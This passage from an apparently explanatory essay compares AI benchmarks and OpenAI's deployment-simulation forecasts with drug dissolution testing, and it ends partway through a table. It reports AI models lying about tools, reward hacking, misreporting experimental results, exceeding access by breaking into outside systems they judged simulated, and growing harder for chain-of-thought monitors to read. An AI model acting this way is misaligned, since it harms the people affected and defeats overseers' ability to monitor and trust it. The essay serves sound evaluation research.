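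To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke existing code or did not fix the problem.

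A score of 60% on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model can deal with 60% of a project's problems unaided. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that a test written to check one particular fix may reject a different fix that works. METR checked a small sample of rejected patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem, so overly strict tests seem to have been rare in this study.

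The gap matters less if it is stable because, as with tablet correlations, a constant error does little harm in a comparison. If the maintainers' acceptance rate were always 24 points below the test score, a buyer could still use the benchmark to compare models. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, by nearly 10 points a year, but this evidence mostly disappears when METR includes only models that held the record when they came out.

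Epoch AI ran a broader check by testing six models on 11 of its own office tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

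That is less useful than it sounds, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The criteria that the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do, which would have misled any reader who trusted the write-up.

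The November round tested newer models, and the outcome was the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, met the employee standard. The index had some predictive value, since the two models that did the best work in October were also at or near the top of it, but leading the index did not mean that a model was good enough to work without supervision.

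Epoch's way of choosing tasks makes such a result more likely. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The finding is therefore consistent with AI doing some of Epoch's work.

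### When ordinary people use the model

METR's maintainers and Epoch's staff were experts who judged finished work. Many users lack that expertise, and they have to explain their problem to the model and interpret its answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 participants. Each person read a description of a medical situation, then had to say which conditions might explain it and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three AI models or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home.

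When given the descriptions directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Scores on standard medical question sets did not predict these failures, and neither did tests in which another AI model played the patient.

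The models had the medical knowledge, but a person talking to one may leave out the symptom that matters or not recognise the right suggestion among several. Communication seems to have been the limiting step, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure it, much as a dissolution test doesn't measure a drug's slow passage across the gut wall.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to the systems of late 2026. A newer model may ask more questions before it answers, which could close much of the gap. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms better or worse. The study is still strong evidence that a model can score near 95% on its own yet give its users no measurable benefit.

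In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

In April 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of them correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. The test did not measure how well a novice with such a model would do in a laboratory, though the scores alone might lead someone to expect the novice to do well.

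Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of real laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

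Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect for these models and novices, but AI may have helped a little, or even quite a lot. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and patience, which a written test does not measure.

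### A compass or a certificate

Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks keep misunderstanding each other because they have different uses in mind. Defenders think of benchmarks as a way for researchers to check whether they are moving in the right direction, while critics object to using them to certify that a system is ready.

Defenders of benchmarks argue that a team changing how it trains a model needs to learn within hours whether each of hundreds of changes helped, and no trial with people could supply that. A rough signal is good enough, because a team that follows a false lead wastes some training time and can go back. The ImageNet retest shows that years of progress on one test can carry over to new data. Scannell and colleagues' calculations about drugs also support the defenders, since they show that a test with a correlation of only 0.5 can still find candidates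 far above the average if it is cheap enough to run on very many of them.

Critics first point out that if a model passes a benchmark and then gives patients bad advice, it harms people who had no say in the test. A company that distrusts a benchmark can try the model on its own staff first, but a regulator often can't, and has to rely on public evidence or act after something has gone wrong. Once a score is part of a rule, more depends on it, but developers also have a reason to train for it, which may make the benchmark less informative.

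Doubts about the quality of the benchmarks add to the critics' case. Epoch reviews benchmarks made by others. Mantell and Stewart report that in its October batch, Epoch judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

Both cases are good, but they support different decisions. Researchers who use a benchmark as a compass need evidence that its rankings hold on new tasks, and they have some. A release decision depends on how often a model will fail in use. In METR's study and the medical study, a reader who estimated that failure rate from the test score would have been much too optimistic. Koyejo accepts that certificates exist in regulated fields such as medical devices and aviation, but says that for open-ended AI systems "we mostly do not yet know how to build" one.

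### Calibrating cheap tests against a few trials

Evaluators could start by tying benchmark results to human studies, as SecureBio suggests. They could run a few uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task, and work out how much models with a given benchmark score improved people's performance. They could then use the benchmark to estimate the uplift from other models. Similarly, a drug company studies several versions of a tablet in people once so that it can rely on the dissolution test later.

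In an invented example, evaluators run trials with three models that score 30%, 45% and 60% on a biology benchmark. Novices using these models complete 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 times as many laboratory steps as people with only the internet. A fourth model scores 52%, and a straight line between the two nearest results gives a predicted ratio of 1.34. Before anyone relied on such predictions, the evaluators would have to run a trial with the fourth model and check how close the result was to 1.34.

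The evaluators would need several kinds of data for this:

- Benchmark scores and trial results for the same models, with the same tools and instructions in both.
- Models that differ enough in ability to produce different results in people, just as the versions of a tablet have to.
- Trials with similar participants, tasks and time limits. Otherwise a change in the volunteers could look like a change in the model.
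- At least one trial that plays no part in fitting the line.

The trials would also have to be larger or use a more sensitive measure than completion of every task. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, and that a model doubles the rate. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, compared with about 76 in the laboratory trial. Counting the steps each person completes would give more information from the same number of people.

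METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a more sensitive measure. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task and only the model differed, the result can be compared directly with the two models' benchmark scores. However, two models are too few to test whether the relationship between benchmark scores and speed-up is linear.

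Extrapolation is a harder problem. EMA forbids it for tablet correlations, but new AI models usually score higher than all earlier ones, so the model that evaluators most want to know about will nearly always score above the range the trials covered. In the invented example, the three trials would provide little evidence about a model that scored 80%. Its developer could run a new trial before release, but the benchmark was supposed to avoid that cost and delay. Once models score close to 100%, evaluators need a harder benchmark, which they would have to calibrate from the beginning.

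Even a well-calibrated benchmark would predict only what the trials measured. A biology benchmark could at best predict how supervised novices perform in a laboratory, and people would still have to judge what that implies about the chance of an attack. A model's own misbehaviour is easier to observe, because a developer can count instances in real conversations after release and compare the count with a forecast.

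## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind and checked some of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave after release. This is probably the closest AI counterpart to an IVIVC. A drug company uses dissolution measurements to predict blood levels, then compares the prediction with levels measured in volunteers. OpenAI similarly uses a new model's rate of misbehaviour in replayed conversations to predict its rate after release, then compares the prediction with the rate in real conversations.

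### Replaying old conversations

Most safety tests can't estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies to 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, but after release only 0.039% of its ordinary replies were hateful. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's growing attention to ordinary conversations, arguing that hateful replies matter less if they are rare in practice.

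Deployment simulation has six steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the old model's.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers write instructions for a grader, another AI model that labels replies. They then freeze those instructions.
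5. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
6. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

In an invented example, a grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment, so the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, it flags 105 of 700,000 real replies, or 15 per 100,000. The prediction error is −33%, and the factor error, the larger rate divided by the smaller, is 1.5.

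This method has no equation to fit, as if a drug company assumed that the fraction of drug absorbed always equals the fraction dissolved. The researchers therefore can't adjust an equation to match old results, but any constant bias in the simulation carries over into the forecast.

The simulation also stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues continued the conversations past that point in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

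### Twenty behaviours and three forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts therefore apply to one part of OpenAI's traffic, much as a correlation between dissolution and drug release in the body applies to one company's tablet.

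The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or shirking, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers made forecasts for each model after the first, which gave them 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the results.

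OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across the 60 pairs. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

The table gives seven of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Prediction error | Factor error |
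|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −4% | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | +28% | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −36% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | −42% | 1.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | −61% | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | −95% | 21 |

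The most impressive forecast concerns lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.4 did this about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers class it as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

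The behaviour's rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, although the forecast of 1.7 implied that it would fall sharply. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because at the rate observed later, 200,000 simulated replies should have contained about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about three. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the simulation and deployment conditions.

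The prediction error of −95% understates how far off this forecast was. A forecast of 68.6 would have been 95% too high, yet less than double the true rate. A forecast of 739 would have been 21 times the true rate, a prediction error of 2,000%. Errors on the low side can never exceed 100%, even for a forecast of zero, so percentages understate how bad a very low forecast is. This hardly matters for tablets, because a prediction 10% too low is off by a factor of only 1.11.

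Factor error weights overestimates and underestimates equally, but their consequences may differ. Chan argues in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that underestimating a model's dangers may be worse than overestimating them, because it may lead a developer to release a harmful model. All five GPT-5.4 forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were too low. A regulator could penalise underestimates more heavily, but Chan points out that developers might respond by overestimating everything.

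The audit for unlisted misbehaviour did better on calculator hacking. When the researchers ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

The researchers also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the audit sometimes missed behaviours that appeared ten times or more, a new one could have been more common than 2.86 per 100,000 and still gone undetected.

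### Why the drug limits don't carry over

Under the FDA's limits for external validation, four of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts would pass with errors of 10% or less, two would be inconclusive, and 14 would fail with errors over 20%. The average error was about 37%.

However, the rate of a rare event is harder to estimate than an average blood level. The upadacitinib study measured a peak concentration in every volunteer who took a tablet, so 20 people were enough for a fairly precise average. Most conversations contain no misbehaviour. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, a simulation of 200,000 replies will contain about ten cases, and chance will typically move that count by about three. Even a perfect simulation would misestimate the rate by more than 20% about half the time.

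Chance doesn't explain the larger errors for common behaviours. At GPT-5.4's observed rate, 200,000 replies would contain about 640 fabricated facts, and random variation would change that count by around 4%, but the forecast was 61% too low.

The predictions also inform different decisions. Under a biowaiver, the FDA allows a drug's peak concentration to change by at most 20%. OpenAI would probably make the same decision about a model whether it expected 10 or 12 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, but it might decide differently if it expected 200. Williams and colleagues say they care mainly about errors large enough to change how common a harm appears to be. They don't set a maximum acceptable error, so a forecast can't pass or fail.

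### Does it beat the tests OpenAI already had?

A developer might only want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers looked at kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the researchers included the behaviours that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation was right for 84% of such changes.

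The simulation has an advantage here because the researchers compared its rate for the new model with its rate for the old one, so a constant bias largely cancels out. The FDA's rule for biowaivers works the same way when it compares two predicted blood levels. But nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Of all 27 changes in disallowed content, large and small, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the difficult prompts predicted 16. Three of the difficult prompts' misses were for extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change.

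To compare the sizes of the errors, the researchers had to turn difficult-prompt scores into rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales between the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and those models' real rates. This is much like a Level C correlation, which relates one dissolution measurement to one blood measurement. Three models are very few for fitting a line, and two of the results show how it can go wrong:

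- For sexual content, the difficult prompts ranked the three earlier models in the reverse of their real order. GPT-5.1 failed the most prompts but had the lowest rate in real use, and GPT-5.2 failed the fewest but had the highest. The line therefore sloped the wrong way. It predicted a rate of 53.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 110.2.
- For non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of the prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed none. Extending the line that far gave a forecast of 0.7, compared with a real rate of 11.4. This is the kind of extrapolation that EMA forbids for tablets.

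The deployment simulation had smaller errors in both cases, with forecasts of 92.1 and 12.0. This is good evidence against using difficult-prompt scores to forecast rates, but weaker evidence for using the simulation, because the method it was compared with was poor.

### Assuming that nothing will change

A stronger baseline is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This takes no work, and it resembles the upadacitinib check, in which predicting the same AUC for every tablet met the FDA's limits. Chan similarly suggests that a developer's predictions should have to beat those of people who know only basic facts about the model.

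The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *N* is the number of real replies in the sample, *K* is the number the grader flagged, and *p* is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. The formula gives more weight to common behaviours, so a forecast that is wrong by a given factor raises the score roughly 100 times as much for a behaviour that is 100 times as common.

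They then tested whether the simulation's average advantage over the difficult prompts could be due to chance. If neither method were better, the difference in each category would be equally likely to favour either one. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to assign the signs of the differences. In 24 of these, the simulation's advantage was at least as large as the observed one, so the *p*-value is 24/512, or 0.047. Across all 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than the assumption of unchanged rates, with a *p*-value of 0.66.

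That second result depended largely on three behaviours. The simulation lost by a wide margin on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and won by a wide margin on lying about tools. Excluding fabricated facts would have given it the better average score, while excluding lying about tools would have more than doubled its deficit.

Williams and colleagues reply that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a method that predicts no change. The simulation had the smaller factor error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. They think the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when there is little change to predict.

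This is a reasonable explanation, and developers most need to know about large changes. But selecting the large changes after the event guarantees that the assumption of no change will look bad. Eight or more wins out of 11 would also happen about one time in nine if each comparison were decided by a fair coin toss.

### Forecasts revised after release

The *p*-values also depend on which version of the forecasts is used. The researchers registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two mistakes.

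| Forecasts | *p*-value against difficult prompts | *p*-value against unchanged rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing results | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing results | 0.047 | 0.66 |

Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team looked at the observed rates until 21 April. If so, they could not have adjusted the simulation to match them. The FDA similarly requires a company to finalize its dissolution test before it evaluates a correlation. Both later corrections made the team's method look worse. One repaired the difficult-prompt forecasts, and the other changed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74, a copying error, to 267.7. The researchers say that the final result against difficult prompts does not count as confirmatory.

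But only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI decided to release the model, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are better evidence of how the improved method could perform on a future model.

### What a correlation of 0.91 leaves out

Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each fabricated facts hundreds of times per 100,000 replies and produced extremist content fewer than five times. A forecast that captured only these stable differences would correlate strongly with the results. Similarly, a chart of predicted and observed peaks for 20 drugs could show a high correlation simply because some drugs come in much larger doses.

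On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates published for GPT-5.4, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Reusing the old rates could therefore have produced nearly all of the simulation's apparent success on this measure.

A fairer test is whether behaviours with larger forecast changes also had larger real changes. That correlation is only about 0.4 across all 20 behaviours, but about 0.7 without calculator hacking. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the forecast and real changes are calculated from the same measured rate for GPT-5.2, so any error in that rate shifts both in the same direction. The simulation does seem to provide real information about change, but a single very bad forecast can largely obscure it.

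OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for release decisions, because a predicted increase in misbehaviour might be an artefact of the simulation. It expects to reduce the largest errors by making the simulation more realistic.

If OpenAI held a model back because of a forecast, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody would learn whether the forecast was right. This is another gap in the evidence, and more realism can't fill it.

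### The same grader on both sides

A laboratory measures dissolution in a vessel and drug concentration in blood, so the blood results will usually reveal an error in the dissolution measurements. In deployment simulation, by contrast, the same AI grader labels both the simulated and the real replies. The study used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, with instructions for each behaviour.

Suppose a new model harasses users in 20 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of the cases. The grader flags 10 per 100,000 both in the simulation and after release, so the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

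False alarms are just as serious when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in 20,000 would produce five false cases per 100,000 replies, more than the total observed rate for extremism or self-harm in GPT-5.4.

Using the same grader before and after release makes sense because, if the researchers changed graders, they could not tell whether a difference came from the model or from the labelling. The comparison establishes that a simulation can predict how often this grader will flag replies. Checking whether the grader is right requires separate evidence, such as human labels on a random sample of both sets of replies.

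Williams and colleagues reply that OpenAI had validated the graders for its earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but they accept that the graders may be imperfect. To detect dishonest behaviour, the graders rely on the model stating its intentions in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

OpenAI has published some human checks of a related tool, the monitor it uses on its employees' coding work. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), staff labelled 21 real records as serious misbehaviour, and the monitor flagged them as serious 97.6% of the time over repeated runs. For 63 borderline records, the figure was 69%. These results are encouraging for clear cases, but they don't measure false alarms and provide little evidence about the ChatGPT graders.

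The problem may be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. A grader might then record less dishonesty even if the model were equally dishonest. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would not reveal this, because the change would affect both the simulated and the real replies. OpenAI says a monitor could notice many severe kinds of misbehaviour from the model's actions alone. That helps less with subtle deception.

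### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

The researchers argued in a forum post also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". OpenAI has published more forecasts since GPT-5.4, but few scorecards.

In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would count as possible harassment. It called the method experimental and said the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that the company could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened, because it had changed the simulation too much since. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority in future.

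In July, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI did not list harassment among the significant differences between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from a change in how it measured harassment. A drug company would have the same difficulty if it changed the stirring speed in its dissolution test after building a correlation.

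OpenAI ran a different check in July. It simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own past conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median factor error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonest and similar behaviour. This check resembles the internal test of a tablet correlation. It can show that a simulation is unrealistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

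OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and make about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulation, which would be worth checking after release given the GPT-5.4 result. It tested each behaviour separately at a threshold that about one comparison in ten would cross by chance, so some of the predicted changes may not be real.

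The simulation of employees' coding work gave a clearer result. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how its staff actually used the model. This is useful confirmation, although it covers only use inside one company, and both sets of figures came from similar AI monitors.

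Results from an August update to GPT-5.6 are another reason to base these forecasts on ordinary conversations rather than difficult ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on that update, describes a test in which an AI model played a difficult user in conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the updated one. OpenAI saw no increase in trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

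In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's report on Astra do not compare July's ChatGPT forecasts with the rates observed after that release.

No group outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication using its own deployment data. Outsiders could run a less accurate version on public chat logs, as OpenAI has done, but they would need the developer's post-release figures to check their forecasts.

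## Models that can recognise a test

OpenAI replays real conversations partly because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Tablets have no equivalent, because a tablet's drug release depends on its physical surroundings, such as the acidity of the liquid and the speed of the paddle. If a test vessel reproduced the conditions in the gut exactly, the tablet would release its drug as it does there.

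Signs of a test in a model's input can affect its output. Suppose an evaluator copies a real job fixing a fault in some code, but asks for the answer in a file called solution.py, as artificial tasks often do. The file name makes the job no easier or harder, and a human programmer would do it the same way, but the model may respond differently because the name suggests a test.

A simple formula gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose a model treats a share *a* of test tasks as tests, and also treats a share *b* of real tasks as tests. It misbehaves at a rate *m* when it treats a task as a test and at a rate *n* when it treats a task as real. If the two sets of tasks are otherwise alike, then:

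rate in the test − rate in deployment = (*a* − *b*) × (*m* − *n*)

The test is accurate if the model is no more likely to treat a test task as a test than it is a real task, or if treating a task as a test doesn't change its behaviour.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and 5% of those it treats as real. It treats half of the test tasks and 5% of the real ones as tests, so it misbehaves in 3% of tasks in the test and 4.8% in deployment. Its successor differs only in recognising 99% of the test tasks. The successor's rate in the test falls to about 1%, which the developer would see as a large improvement, but its rate in deployment is still 4.8%.

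This error grows as models get better at recognising tests, so it doesn't cancel out when a developer compares two models. A correlation built on older models could therefore fail for a new one even if the tasks stay the same.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers can ask a model to classify a transcript as a test or as real use. They can also count how often a model's output includes an unprompted statement that it is in a test. But recognising a test biases the score only if it changes what the model does, and researchers have to measure that separately.

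Williams and colleagues made the first two measurements on GPT-5.2. A fresh copy of the model read each complete transcript and classified it. An AI monitor searched the original model's chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
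|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming, such as deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
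| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The model identified nearly every traditional test, public or private. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

These classifications show what GPT-5.2 could infer when asked directly and given the whole transcript. While doing the tasks, it mentioned being tested much less often. Even the 26.8% figure comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the others, the model never mentioned being tested, although the classifier recognised nearly all of those transcripts as tests too. An evaluator who finds no such statements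 therefore can't conclude that the model would fail to recognise the test.

Williams and colleagues came closer to the third measurement by having monitors rate from 0 to 100 how much metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average rating was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are a reason for concern, but they rely on the model's own account of its reasoning and don't show whether metagaming made the model behave better or worse.

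Anthropic's recent audits leave the same question open. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The complaint is fair, because a model that recognises an audit might behave better than it otherwise would, making the results too optimistic, or might misbehave more freely because it assumes that nothing is at stake.

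### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

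The four models reached different conclusions about where they were. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as an elaborate simulation. An internal research model spent a long time checking and decided it was on a complete replica, although most of what it found pointed to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise, after trying and failing to abandon the task.

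The research model eventually identified its mistake and then stopped immediately. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about one time in 20.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that this explanation relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to both the faulty set-up and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done.

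The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received from outside systems, one result at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of cases.

Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it carried out the plan, the figure was close to zero. The model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13%).

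Training may have encouraged the mistake. Many of Claude's training tasks run in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by saying that its environment was simulated. This was true in those episodes, but the model also used the excuse in an environment that was real.

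These incidents differ from the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use. A model that takes more risks when it thinks it is in a test may look worse in tests than in ordinary use. But it is dangerous whenever it mistakes real use for a test, and *b* in the formula is the share of real use in which it does so. GPT-5.2's classifier made that mistake in about 1 in 20 real conversations, although the model almost never raised the idea unprompted.

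### Changing the evidence

To find out whether a belief causes an action, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the action changes. Anthropic did this by editing the incident transcripts and letting the models continue from the edited point. The table shows how often a model went on with actions it should not have taken.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Went on without it | Went on with it |
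|---|---|---|---|
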